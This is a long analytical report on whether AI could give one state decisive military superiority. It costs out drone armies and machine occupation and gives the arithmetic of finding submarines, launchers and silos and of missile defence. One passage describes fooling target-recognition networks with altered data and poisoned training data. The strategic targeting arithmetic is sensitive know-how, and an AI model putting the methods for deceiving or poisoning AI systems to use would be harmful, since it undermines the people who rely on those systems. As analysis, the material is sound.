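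Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, but thinks drone swarms can make offensives viable again if commanders have a clear plan for using them. Drones could spread out over a wide area and still arrive at the same target together, which is hard for tanks. He examines American operations in Kaliningrad (a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania), the South China Sea and the Baltics, all of which are much smaller than conquering a major power.

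Weisiger concedes that swarms moving at superhuman speed might overcome the defences that make today's offensives so difficult. But he has two other reasons for doubt: opponents adapt to whatever is beating them, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and nets, and no system survives long on a battlefield with this much firepower. The attacker therefore has to keep replacing its machines, and how fast it can do so limits what its AI can achieve. If the defenders destroy 5,000 drones a day and 4,000 new ones arrive, the force shrinks by 1,000 a day.

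He thinks the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't will keep growing, but he expects a much smaller gap when the weaker side is an advanced military that lacks only AGI. For example, much of the benefit of speed comes from simpler AI that such a military could already have.

### Could factories keep up?

Automated factories are the obvious answer to Weisiger's point about replacements. How much they would have to produce depends on how long each drone lasts. In *The Arsenal of Autonomy*, Xen and Creedican write that a good drone battalion can fly 50 to 100 drones at once and has thousands more in stock. (Xen is the pseudonym of an American special operations veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces.) They report that even drones designed to return rarely complete more than several missions.

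If each drone lasted five missions and flew one a day, a force would need 200,000 new drones every day, or 73 million a year, to keep a million in action. In 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones, and Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. The United States started later. *The Pentagon Moves to Mass Production of Unmanned Systems* (title translated), a Russian trade article by Aleksandr Ageev, describes an American programme to produce 340,000 cheap attack drones by 2028 and cut their price from about $5,000 to $2,300.

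So the million-drone force would need about 16 times as many drones a year as Ukraine planned to buy, which is only four doublings. If automated factories could double their output every three months, the increase would take a year. If output doubled once a year, it would take four years, and a rival would have plenty of time to respond.

At $2,300 each, 73 million drones would cost about $168 billion, less than a fifth of what the United States spends on its military each year, so money would not be the main obstacle. A force of a billion drones, lost at the same rate, would cost $168 trillion a year, more than the world produces. Amodei's "millions" of drones are therefore much more plausible than his "billions", unless drones become far cheaper or last far longer.

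An attacker would need far fewer drones in a short war. If the defence collapsed within 30 days, the attacker would use up about six million drones on top of the first million, and it could make all of those in advance. Weisiger's supply limit matters most in a long war, so a defender has good reason to give up ground slowly and keep its army intact.

These figures are for short-range drones, and distance could change them a lot. According to Xen and Creedican, the better teams flying small quadcopters in Ukraine can now reach a little over 50 kilometres, and the dedicated drone battalions usually operate out to 80. Moscow is more than 400 kilometres from the nearest NATO border. Keating argues in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles* that drones in the Pacific would need a range of nearly 2,000 nautical miles (about 3,700 kilometres) to be useful, which makes each one much more expensive. An attacker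 could instead carry small drones forward on ships, trucks or larger drones, but those carriers are easier targets.

Robots can replace factory workers, but the factories still need materials and parts. China makes about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets used in small electric motors and more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. If the United States built a drone army to use against China, it would depend on China for parts until it had built its own mines, refineries and battery plants. China would not depend on the United States in the same way, although it might struggle to get the best chips.

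Armies also have to learn to use what the factories make. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks the Pentagon has to get through. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that masses of cheap drones could help the United States defeat a major power that has larger forces, but only after it changes almost everything from training to facilities. Good AI would remove some of this work. A drone that flies itself needs no trained pilot, and an AI could draft new doctrine overnight, though officers would still have to test the doctrine and trust it.

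A large machine army is still possible. Industry already makes more than a billion smartphones a year, which are at least as intricate as a small drone. Mines, battery plants and machine tools are the main limits on how quickly such an army could be built, and a lead in software helps least with these.

### Twenty per thousand

If autonomous forces defeat a country's military, the attacker still has to control the country. Military planners often assume that an occupier facing resistance needs 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants, including local police and soldiers who work with it. In a country of 40 million people, the occupier would need 800,000 personnel.

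In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, popularized the figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants by pointing out that Britain had used roughly that many in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army and Marine Corps called it a commonly accepted minimum in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. But the number needed varies greatly with how much people resist. In occupied Germany after the Second World War, the American constabulary had only about two men per 1,000 inhabitants of its zone.

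The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), using 171 campaigns since the First World War. Larger forces did somewhat better, but he found no threshold, at 20 or any other level, above which success became likely. The comparison may understate how much numbers help, since governments tend to send the most troops to the worst rebellions. Even so, it gives a conqueror no reason to think that 800,000 soldiers or autonomous weapons would be enough.

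Machines could probably do more of an occupying soldier's work than people assume. Drones can patrol streets and watch a border, and armed ones can guard a depot or attack a group of fighters. AI can also translate, listen to phone calls, question people and process tax records, work that used to require many educated staff. Searching a cellar or repairing a substation is harder and would need capable ground robots. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* notes that today's AI-enabled forces still depend on support staff behind the front, who have become valuable targets. A resistance movement would attack those staff first.

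The hardest task is deciding whom to act against. Suppose 40,000 of the 40 million inhabitants belong to the resistance, and an AI system correctly identifies 99 per cent of them but wrongly accuses 1 per cent of everyone else. It would accuse 39,600 real members and almost 400,000 innocent people. About ten in eleven of the accused would be innocent, and arresting or killing them would give their families a new reason to join the resistance. If the false-accusation rate were one in 10,000, only about 4,000 of the accused would be innocent. Very good AI could therefore make an occupation much more precise, if resisters left enough traces to distinguish them from their neighbours. They would try hard not to, for instance by giving up phones and passing messages by hand.

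### A drone for every citizen

In the extreme version of machine occupation, a drone follows every person. The example used here is a small quadcopter that weighs about a kilogram, uses 100 watts in flight and stays up for half an hour. If it then needs an hour and a half to return, recharge and get back to its post, keeping one in the air all the time takes four drones. The table compares keeping one drone in the air for each of 40 million citizens with keeping 20 in the air for every 1,000 citizens, the ratio in the planning rule for soldiers. The figures are based on a price of $2,300 per drone, video at 2 megabits per second, batteries that last 300 flights and one crash in every 100,000 flights.

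| | One in the air per citizen | 20 in the air per 1,000 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the air | 40 million | 800,000 |
| Drones needed in total | 160 million | 3.2 million |
| Purchase cost | $368 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Electricity per year | 35 terawatt-hours | 0.7 terawatt-hours |
| Live video | 80 terabits per second | 1.6 terabits per second |
| Replacement batteries per year | 2.3 billion | 47 million |
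| Crashes per day | 19,200 | 384 |

A drone for every citizen looks close to unworkable with present technology, more because of the demands of running the force than because of its purchase price. It would use about a fifth as much electricity as Poland, which has a slightly smaller population, and would draw it from a grid that the resistance could sabotage. Its batteries would equal around a tenth of world demand for lithium-ion cells in 2024. Its video would amount to several times the peak traffic at Frankfurt's internet exchange, one of the world's largest, and most of it would have to travel by radio. Drones that analysed their own video and reported only what seemed important could cut this traffic by 99 per cent or more, but the operators would still have to deal with 19,200 crashed drones a day.

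The smaller force is quite feasible, since it needs fewer drones than Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 and costs less than many countries spend on their armies. If residents destroyed 1 per cent of the drones in the air each day with shotguns and nets, the occupier would have to replace another 8,000 a day, or 2.9 million a year, which is expensive but possible. The occupier could save most of the electricity by fixing cameras to buildings and keeping the armed drones in boxes on rooftops until it needed them.

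Such a force could probably stop people from gathering openly or driving around with weapons. That might satisfy a conqueror that only wanted to stop its rival from rearming. It would be much less useful to one that wanted taxes and working factories, because a drone can detect whether an engineer has turned up at the power station but can't easily detect whether she is doing the job badly on purpose. Robots might eventually do such jobs too. The conqueror would then have little need for the population's cooperation and less reason to keep the population alive.

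## Technical studies: finding and destroying nuclear forces

A state whose machines could defeat a nuclear power's army would still want to destroy that country's missiles before anyone fired them. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that this is becoming easier. States have mostly protected their nuclear weapons with concrete or by hiding them, but Lieber and Press argue that more accurate weapons have made concrete less useful and better sensors have made hiding harder. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that a state could use small satellites and machine learning to track an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, but that the enemy could use much the same technology to deceive it.

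Navies keep their real detection ranges secret, so published studies rely on physics, simulations and public descriptions of sensors. The studies are therefore a better guide to what a search would involve than to how well any navy would do today.

### Why submarines are hard to detect

Radar can find an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, but it is almost useless under water. As the Hoover Institution explains, electromagnetic radiation, including radio waves and light, travels badly through seawater. Low-frequency sound travels much better, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. But layers of warm and cold water bend sound, the seabed scatters it, and noise from ships and waves masks it. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep parts of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. It also notes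 that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Passive sonar listens for the sounds a submarine makes, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can also detect a silent submarine. However, the submarine's crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so they have time to leave. The table gives Stefanick's ranges, except for the laser depth, which comes from Pimpale.

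| Method | Reported range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | 1–6 km against a slow submarine, 3–49 km against a fast one | Gives a direction but no reliable distance |
| Long passive array on the seabed | 5–63 km (slow), 50–90 km (fast) | Stays in one place, and an enemy can jam it or cut its cables |
| Active sonar in the Yellow Sea | Typically 3.5–5 km | Reveals itself |
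| Magnetic sensor | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | The signal falls with the cube of distance |
| Electric-field sensor | Tens of metres | Useful mainly in mines |
| Laser on a satellite | Perhaps 200 m below the surface | Clouds, decoys, weak reflections |
| Radar on a satellite | Sees the surface wakes of some fast, shallow submarines | Slow or deep submarines, wind |

The passive sonar figures come from a Chinese study of foreign sensors in the roughly 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. Missile submarines normally patrol slowly, so the shorter ranges apply. The magnetic signal is even less promising, because a sensor has to be 216 times as sensitive (6³) to detect a submarine six times as far away, and it then also picks up many more things that aren't submarines.

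AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described software that would merge sonar, magnetic readings and radar images of the sea surface, and notice patterns a human analyst would miss. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a sensor network makes a million checks an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000 checks. It will produce 240 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten real submarines. The operators can make the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more real submarines. Better software improves this trade-off without removing it, and the neural networks that Stefanick reviewed still did worse as the signal got fainter.

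### How long a search takes

If a submarine moves around at random, searchers can never be sure they have covered the right place, because it may move into water they have already checked. The chance of having found it after time *t* is

1 − e^(−*vwt*/*A*),

where *v* is the searcher's speed, *w* is the width of the strip its sonar covers, and *A* is the area to search. The chance rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and it never reaches 100 per cent.

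Stefanick applies this to an American hunt for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", seas near home that their own ships and aircraft protect. He assumes each missile submarine has 600,000 square kilometres to hide in, and sends two American attack submarines into each area, moving at 10 kilometres an hour and hearing everything within 10 kilometres. After about 180 days, each pair would have a 95 per cent chance of having found its missile submarine, and the chance that all five had been found would be 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five would be only about 10 per cent.

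These assumptions favor the hunters. Their sonar never raises a false alarm, they know which area each target is in, and nobody attacks them. The hunt would also require ten attack submarines, and the United States has only about 25 in each ocean. American missile submarines patrol an area at least ten times larger, so finding them would take at least ten times as long.

A large enough machine force could shorten the search. Finding all five submarines within a day, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 3,900 searchers instead of ten, by the same formula. That is far fewer than the millions of drones Amodei imagines, but each searcher would need the speed and sonar of an attack submarine and would have to be quiet enough not to alert its target.

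### Following submarines from port

An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following each one from the moment it leaves harbour. The US Navy did this to Soviet submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", whether in port or at sea.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, studies this contest. Winter-Levy, summarising their work on 80,000 Hours, said the United States tracked Soviet submarines better from the 1960s to the 1980s than people usually acknowledge, although never well enough for a disarming first strike. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet navy was slow to adapt. The episode is the best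 reason not to treat submarines as naturally invulnerable, since a superpower's submarine force was exposed for perhaps twenty years.

The American navy's Cold War tracking of Soviet missile submarines would be difficult to repeat. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and the newest Russian missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones. China's are noisier, but a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. A missile submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly sensors on the seabed, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

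Some people expect underwater drones to take over this job. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and follow missile submarines. The drones' main weakness is endurance. A Chinese study cited by Stefanick calculated that a large American drone, if given a better power source, could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or about 2,780 kilometres at half that speed. At the higher speed, its power would run out in little more than a day, whereas a nuclear submarine can stay at sea for months.

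Drones could take turns following a submarine, but each would need another nearby to take over. Stefanick assumes that they can signal to each other over 10 kilometres and concludes that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical, which is certainly true for today's navies but less obviously true for a state with automated factories. At $10 million each, 100,000 drones would cost $1 trillion, or $100 billion if costs fell tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts. The better objection is that the submarine's crew would probably hear a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometres and realise they were being followed. If the drones could communicate over only 5 kilometres, the attacker would need about 400,000.

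### Satellites over the ocean

Pimpale argued in June 2026 that a country with a large AI lead could build enough satellites to expose submarines at scale. Some would look for submarines' wakes using synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a detailed picture as the satellite moves and works at night and through cloud. Others would carry lidar, which fires laser pulses and times the reflections, and could in principle detect a stationary submarine. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. He notes that the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

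Cheap satellites would allow more frequent imaging. Fetter and Sankaran compare a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s, which weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, with a modern one that weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can resolve objects one-twentieth the size. The cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500, and could fall to $500.

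However, looking more often helps little when a submarine's wake is barely detectable. In a Chinese simulation quoted by Stefanick, the chance of detecting a wake by radar dropped sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, if the wind was strong, or if the radar's distance from the sea was large compared with its speed. Averaging 100 independent images can make a faint signal ten times clearer, but the submarine moves between images, and there are many other wakes in the sea. Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite radar could reliably detect a slow, deep submarine while keeping false alarms low.

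Lidar is limited instead by the loss of light in seawater. If clear seawater removes 3 per cent of the light in each metre, a pulse that travels down 100 metres and back returns with about 0.2 per cent of its strength. A pulse from 200 metres returns with about five millionths, before any losses at the surface or in the air. So even if lidar can reach Pimpale's 200-metre limit in very clear water, a submarine at that depth would be far harder to detect than one at 100 metres.

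Stefanick estimates that a satellite laser would need about 2,000 pulses a second, and around 2 kilowatts of power, to scan a single line along its path. Lines 100 metres apart would cross most submarines, which are about 170 metres long. At orbital speed, one beam could cover about 2,500 square kilometres an hour, so checking 10 million square kilometres every hour would take about 4,000 beams over the area at all times. Since satellites spend most of each orbit elsewhere, the whole constellation might need 200,000 beams. An AI-run space industry could perhaps build that many, but it could do little about clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time, or about an enemy who floats submarine-sized decoys just below the surface.

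Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for "the next 20 years and beyond". The physical limits support this conclusion, but it also assumes that the main powers' sensors will improve roughly in parallel and that countries hiding submarines will see new threats coming. If AI put one country decades ahead, that assumption would fail. Stefanick urges the United States to keep studying the ocean in case some unexpected combination of sensors works. Pimpale's satellites don't seem to be such a combination, at least against submarines that stay slow and deep.

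### Mobile launchers

A mobile missile launcher has less room to hide than a submarine, and air doesn't block radar as seawater does. Its crew can still hide it under a bridge, in a tunnel or under netting, and move it at night or when no satellite is overhead. But in peacetime, most Russian and Chinese launchers sit in garrisons whose locations their enemies know. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea, because almost all other forces would be at known locations.

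Once the launchers disperse, AI could help a great deal in finding them. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades, which gives software plenty of images to learn from. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret American effort to use AI to find launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that image recognition might shrink the area to search, and so the area to bomb, by orders of magnitude. He also noted that rivals might not notice such a breakthrough because, unlike an ocean full of new sensors, better software analyzing old pictures would not be visible to them.

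An attacker who uses a picture to target a mobile launcher has to allow for how far it could move before the warhead arrives. If the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it. The table is based on the assumption that one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres.

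| Minutes since the last sighting | Possible distance | Area to destroy | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 |
| 15 | 10 km | 314 km² | 7 |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 26 |
| 60 | 40 km | 5,027 km² | 101 |

At 30 minutes, destroying 100 launchers would take 2,600 warheads, about 70 per cent of the American stockpile. These numbers are too high because real launchers need roads, but the pattern holds. *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, argues that pessimists about survival have overlooked this pattern. A launcher can move tens of kilometres unseen in the tens of minutes between satellite passes. One commercial company plans to photograph a given spot up to 30 times a day, which would still leave an average gap of 48 minutes.

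Thomas MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021) is the most thorough study of hiding and finding nuclear forces. He designed constellations of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect moving launchers, and calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty about the launchers' locations. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Cheap satellites and AI-assisted engineering could greatly reduce that cost, so his cost estimate will probably become outdated before the rest of his argument.

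MacDonald's evidence on countermeasures should remain valid for longer. He found that several cheap or already available countermeasures worked against radar tracking, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani described some of the countermeasures in MacDonald's later work: putting netting over roads, building decoys that look and move like launchers, and, in a crisis, shooting down satellites to open gaps in their coverage. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's launchers persistently, although he warned that the huge American arsenal meant the launchers' survival was "not guaranteed".

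A country hiding its nuclear forces can also attack the image-recognition software used to find them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) explains that carefully altered data can make a neural network misidentify images with high confidence, and that tampering with its training data can make it learn the wrong thing altogether. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines such threats to satellite image analysis and cites research on patterned patches that camouflage objects from aerial detectors. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a country planning a strike would need to know that its models had not been fooled.

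Real hunts for launchers have had mixed results. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition pilots could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile Scud launcher. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025, after spending years placing agents and drones inside the country. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. That made a large difference in a conventional war, but if Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the surviving two-thirds would have been enough to destroy Israel several times over.

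CSIS also estimates how much of China's nuclear force would survive an American strike, using a model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang. Very few mobile missiles would survive if China's forces were at their peacetime readiness. If China had dispersed the missiles, a strike in the 2030s might leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. China keeps one missile submarine at sea, but its missiles can't reach most of the United States from protected waters. By this estimate, China could retaliate with far fewer than its total of 620 warheads.

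Even so, CSIS thinks the attack would be very difficult. The United States would have to keep about half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and conventional missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China. Aircraft and drones could wait over an area for a launcher to appear, but only if the United States already controlled the air. A drone army would matter most here, because if it had won the air war, it could search roads and tunnels from close up instead of relying on satellites. But by then the defender would have had strong reasons to disperse its launchers and decide whether to use them.

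### Silos

Silos are the easiest targets to find, since anyone can see them in commercial satellite pictures. Until recently, they were safe mostly because missiles missed. If *R* is the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and half of all warheads land within distance *C* of their target, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²).

When *R* and *C* are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving *C* raises it to 94 per cent. Doubling *R* would have the same effect, but the warhead would have to be eight times as powerful, because *R* grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power.

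Lieber and Press calculated how better accuracy has improved American missiles' chances of destroying a silo. Against a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, a land-based missile's chance of success rose from 54 per cent in 1985 to 74 per cent in 2017, and a submarine-launched missile's rose from 9 to 80 per cent. If an attacker fired two submarine-launched missiles at each of 200 silos, and each shot were independent, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and only eight in 2017. CSIS estimates that none of China's silos would survive at present, and no more than two or three would in 2035.

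Better accuracy would also let an attacker use smaller warheads. Lieber and Press modelled a strike on a handful of North Korean targets. They found that large warheads exploding at ground level could kill millions of people, mostly through fallout, while small ones exploding in the air would kill far fewer. Pimpale thinks that future guidance systems could reduce deaths in a strike on a major power from millions to tens of thousands, making leaders more willing to order one.

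Smaller warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where the target is. A warhead with a thousandth of the power has about a tenth of the destructive radius, so it has to land ten times closer to a silo. It also covers only about a hundredth of the area, so the attacker would need a hundred times as many warheads to destroy a launcher hidden somewhere within a 20-kilometre circle. A strike on dispersed mobile missiles would therefore still need large warheads, unless the attacker could track each launcher almost continuously.

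Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept that silos are vulnerable but dispute their claims about sensors. Lieber and Press's main test case for tracking launchers was North Korea, and China is about 80 times larger. Even Pimpale, who broadly agrees with them, says that their earlier paper on a first strike, published in 2006, made several optimistic assumptions. A secret American study from 1983, which he also mentions, found that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions, but the United States never came close to testing this.

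The calculations for silos also assume that the missiles are still inside when the warheads arrive. A missile takes up to 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a government that launches on warning could empty its silos in that time. Pimpale suggests firing missiles on low trajectories from submarines near the coast. These could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while leaders would probably need at least fifteen to assess the attack and respond. The survival of silos therefore depends more on warning systems and the nuclear command network than on any improvement AI could make to missile accuracy.

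### Why near-perfect is not enough

An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has to succeed against every weapon, so small chances of failure add up. Suppose the enemy has 10 missile submarines at sea and the outcome for each is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all 10 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
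| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, it has a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one, and a single American submarine carries roughly 80 to 100 warheads. The attacker in the earlier arithmetic, who stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000, could accept a risk of only 1 per cent, so it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each submarine. It would also have to do equally well against the launchers and silos. If it had a 99 per cent chance of completely destroying each kind of weapon, its chance of destroying all three would be only 97 per cent.

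In practice, the outcomes would be correlated, which makes complete success more likely. The attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against every submarine, so if they failed against one, they might well fail against the others. Suppose a detection method has a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it useless. The chance of destroying each submarine is still 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten is also 95 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the outcomes were independent.

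Correlated errors also make total failure more likely. The chance that all ten submarines would survive is less than one in a trillion if errors are independent, but one in twenty with the hidden flaw. The attacker can't reduce that risk by adding more sensors of the same kind, because they would all share the flaw. It would need a second method that relied on different physics and failed for different reasons, and the physical limits on magnetic, laser and radar detection leave few candidates.

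Testing is the usual way to find hidden flaws. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, an attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. It could practise on its own submarines, but these may sound different from the enemy's and would not use the enemy's decoys. It could also quietly track enemy submarines in peacetime and check its results by counting the boats in port, much as Jeremiah's navy did. That would provide real evidence about detection, and more rehearsal than sceptics usually allow for. But the attacker would have to start the war to learn whether the method still worked after the enemy had gone on alert, or whether hundreds of weapons could hit every target within minutes.

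### Deception and searches that may have no solution

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that AI may help hiders more than finders. In a 2019 article, he and Marjory Blumenthal called deception "AI's killer app". On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani used his argument to question whether a state could ever be certain that it had found all of an enemy's weapons. The state would also have to be certain that it had seen through every trick, and the enemy would be using AI to design them.

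A navy can make a decoy without AI by recording one of its own submarines and playing the recording through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, distance weakens the high-frequency sounds that might expose the recording as fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometres. Because such decoys are already easy to make, Stefanick expects AI to improve them but not revolutionise them.

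A decoy has to fool every sensor that the finder uses, a difficulty for the hider that Geist tends to understate. A loudspeaker can sound like a submarine but doesn't have the magnetic field of a huge steel hull, and a plywood launcher may look right in a photograph but wrong on radar. If a country with far better AI invented a sensor unknown to its rival, the rival would not know what to imitate. Even so, a hider with enough real submarines and launchers can survive some failures of deception.

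Geist also argues that some search problems may be computationally intractable, meaning that even an extremely advanced AI could not solve them in any useful time. For example, if sensors report ten possible submarines every hour, and tracking software has to decide which reports belong to the same vessel, there are 10²⁴ ways to link one report from each hour of a single day. The software doesn't have to check them all, because it can rule out most of them as requiring a submarine to move impossibly fast. Winter-Levy said he wouldn't go as far as Geist, and that seems right, since a good answer would be enough here, as with the NP-hard problems in the RAND study.

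The RAND study's stronger point, about missing information, applies here too. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can lose its target even with unlimited computing power, because the reports don't contain enough information to tell the real track from the false ones. The hider can therefore protect itself by adding noise and false targets, even if its AI is much worse than the searcher's.

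### What destroying 90 per cent is worth

All of this makes it very unlikely that an attacker using known technology could destroy every weapon of a large nuclear power on alert. It is much more plausible that AI could help an attacker destroy most of them. Believers in assured destruction think this would hardly matter, while supporters of damage limitation think it could save millions of lives.

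Whether destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is worthwhile depends partly on the arsenal's size. Russia has about 2,600 warheads assigned to its long-range forces, so such an attack would leave 260. The twenty largest American metropolitan areas hold more than a third of the country's people, and 260 warheads could devastate all of them many times over. Against Russia, the academics who call 90 per cent nearly pointless have the better case. North Korea has at most about 60 warheads, and losing 90 per cent would leave it with six. That reduction would matter enormously because it could spare the people in as many as 54 places, although six detonations would still be the worst disaster in American history.

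China is between these cases. Fewer than 30 surviving warheads, the CSIS figure, would still cause horrifying losses, but advocates of missile defence hope to stop an attack that small. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should not try to limit damage from China in this way, because the attempt would gain little and make a crisis more dangerous. Long and Green are more sympathetic to the idea, partly because American intelligence was so successful against Soviet submarines.

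The average number of surviving warheads can also mislead. Britain's weapons at sea are normally all on one submarine, so an attacker will destroy either all of them or none. If the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking the submarine, about four warheads survive on average, but the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of facing about 40.

Supporters of damage limitation usually compare a strike with the nuclear attack they think is coming anyway. If war is certain, losing two cities is better than losing twenty. But a would-be conqueror can avoid losing any by not attacking. In the earlier arithmetic, an attacker stood to gain 10 and to lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. Even if a strike cut that loss to 100, the attacker would still expect to lose far more than it gained, because leaving some weapons intact would make retaliation almost certain.

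The ability to destroy 90 per cent would be more useful to a conqueror as a threat held in reserve. The conqueror could invade with drones and strike the victim's nuclear forces only if they seemed about to launch. With its possible loss reduced to 100, it could accept a 9 per cent risk of nuclear war instead of 1 per cent, and might attempt invasions it would otherwise avoid. But it would get this benefit only by firing before the victim did. The victim would know this, and would have a strong reason to launch early.

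## Technical studies: missile defence and attacks on nuclear command

An attacker that destroyed most of a country's nuclear weapons would still have to stop the rest from being used. It could try to shoot down the surviving missiles after launch, or prevent the launch by cutting the country's leaders off from their forces. Physicists have debated missile defence in public for decades, so there are fairly good estimates of what it would require. Outsiders are mostly guessing about nuclear command networks, because nearly everything important about them is secret.

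### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, its engines burn brightly and it still carries all its warheads, so one hit can stop them all. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they re-enter the atmosphere and reach their targets in less than a minute.

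The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes the defender's problem in each phase of a missile's flight. An interceptor must start close to the launch site to catch a missile in the boost phase. A terminal defence has so little time that it can protect only one city or base. The midcourse phase allows more time, but warheads are hard to tell from decoys in space.

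The physicists and engineers behind the study considered only the missiles that North Korea might have within 15 years, and concluded that American defences would probably remain poor even against those. Laura Grego, one of the study's co-chairs, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has criticised American missile defence plans since the 1980s. But some of the study's assumptions favour the defence. For instance, it assumes that interceptors never malfunction and don't have to protect Alaska or the northern cities.

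### Balloons and warheads

The only system that protects the American mainland from long-range missiles works in the midcourse phase, when warheads are coasting through space. It has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, which destroy warheads by crashing into them. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon used as a decoy keeps pace with a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that every object looks like a decoy. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only in the last ten seconds or so.

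The United States plans to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, so one missile carrying a single warhead and ten good decoys could use up all of them.

The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Four shots would destroy a warhead 96 per cent of the time if each had an independent 55 per cent chance of success, but the four interceptors might share a design flaw or all home in on the same decoy balloon. The tests were fairly easy. In every successful one, the testers picked a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. Any decoys they used were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and they programmed the interceptor to look for the difference.

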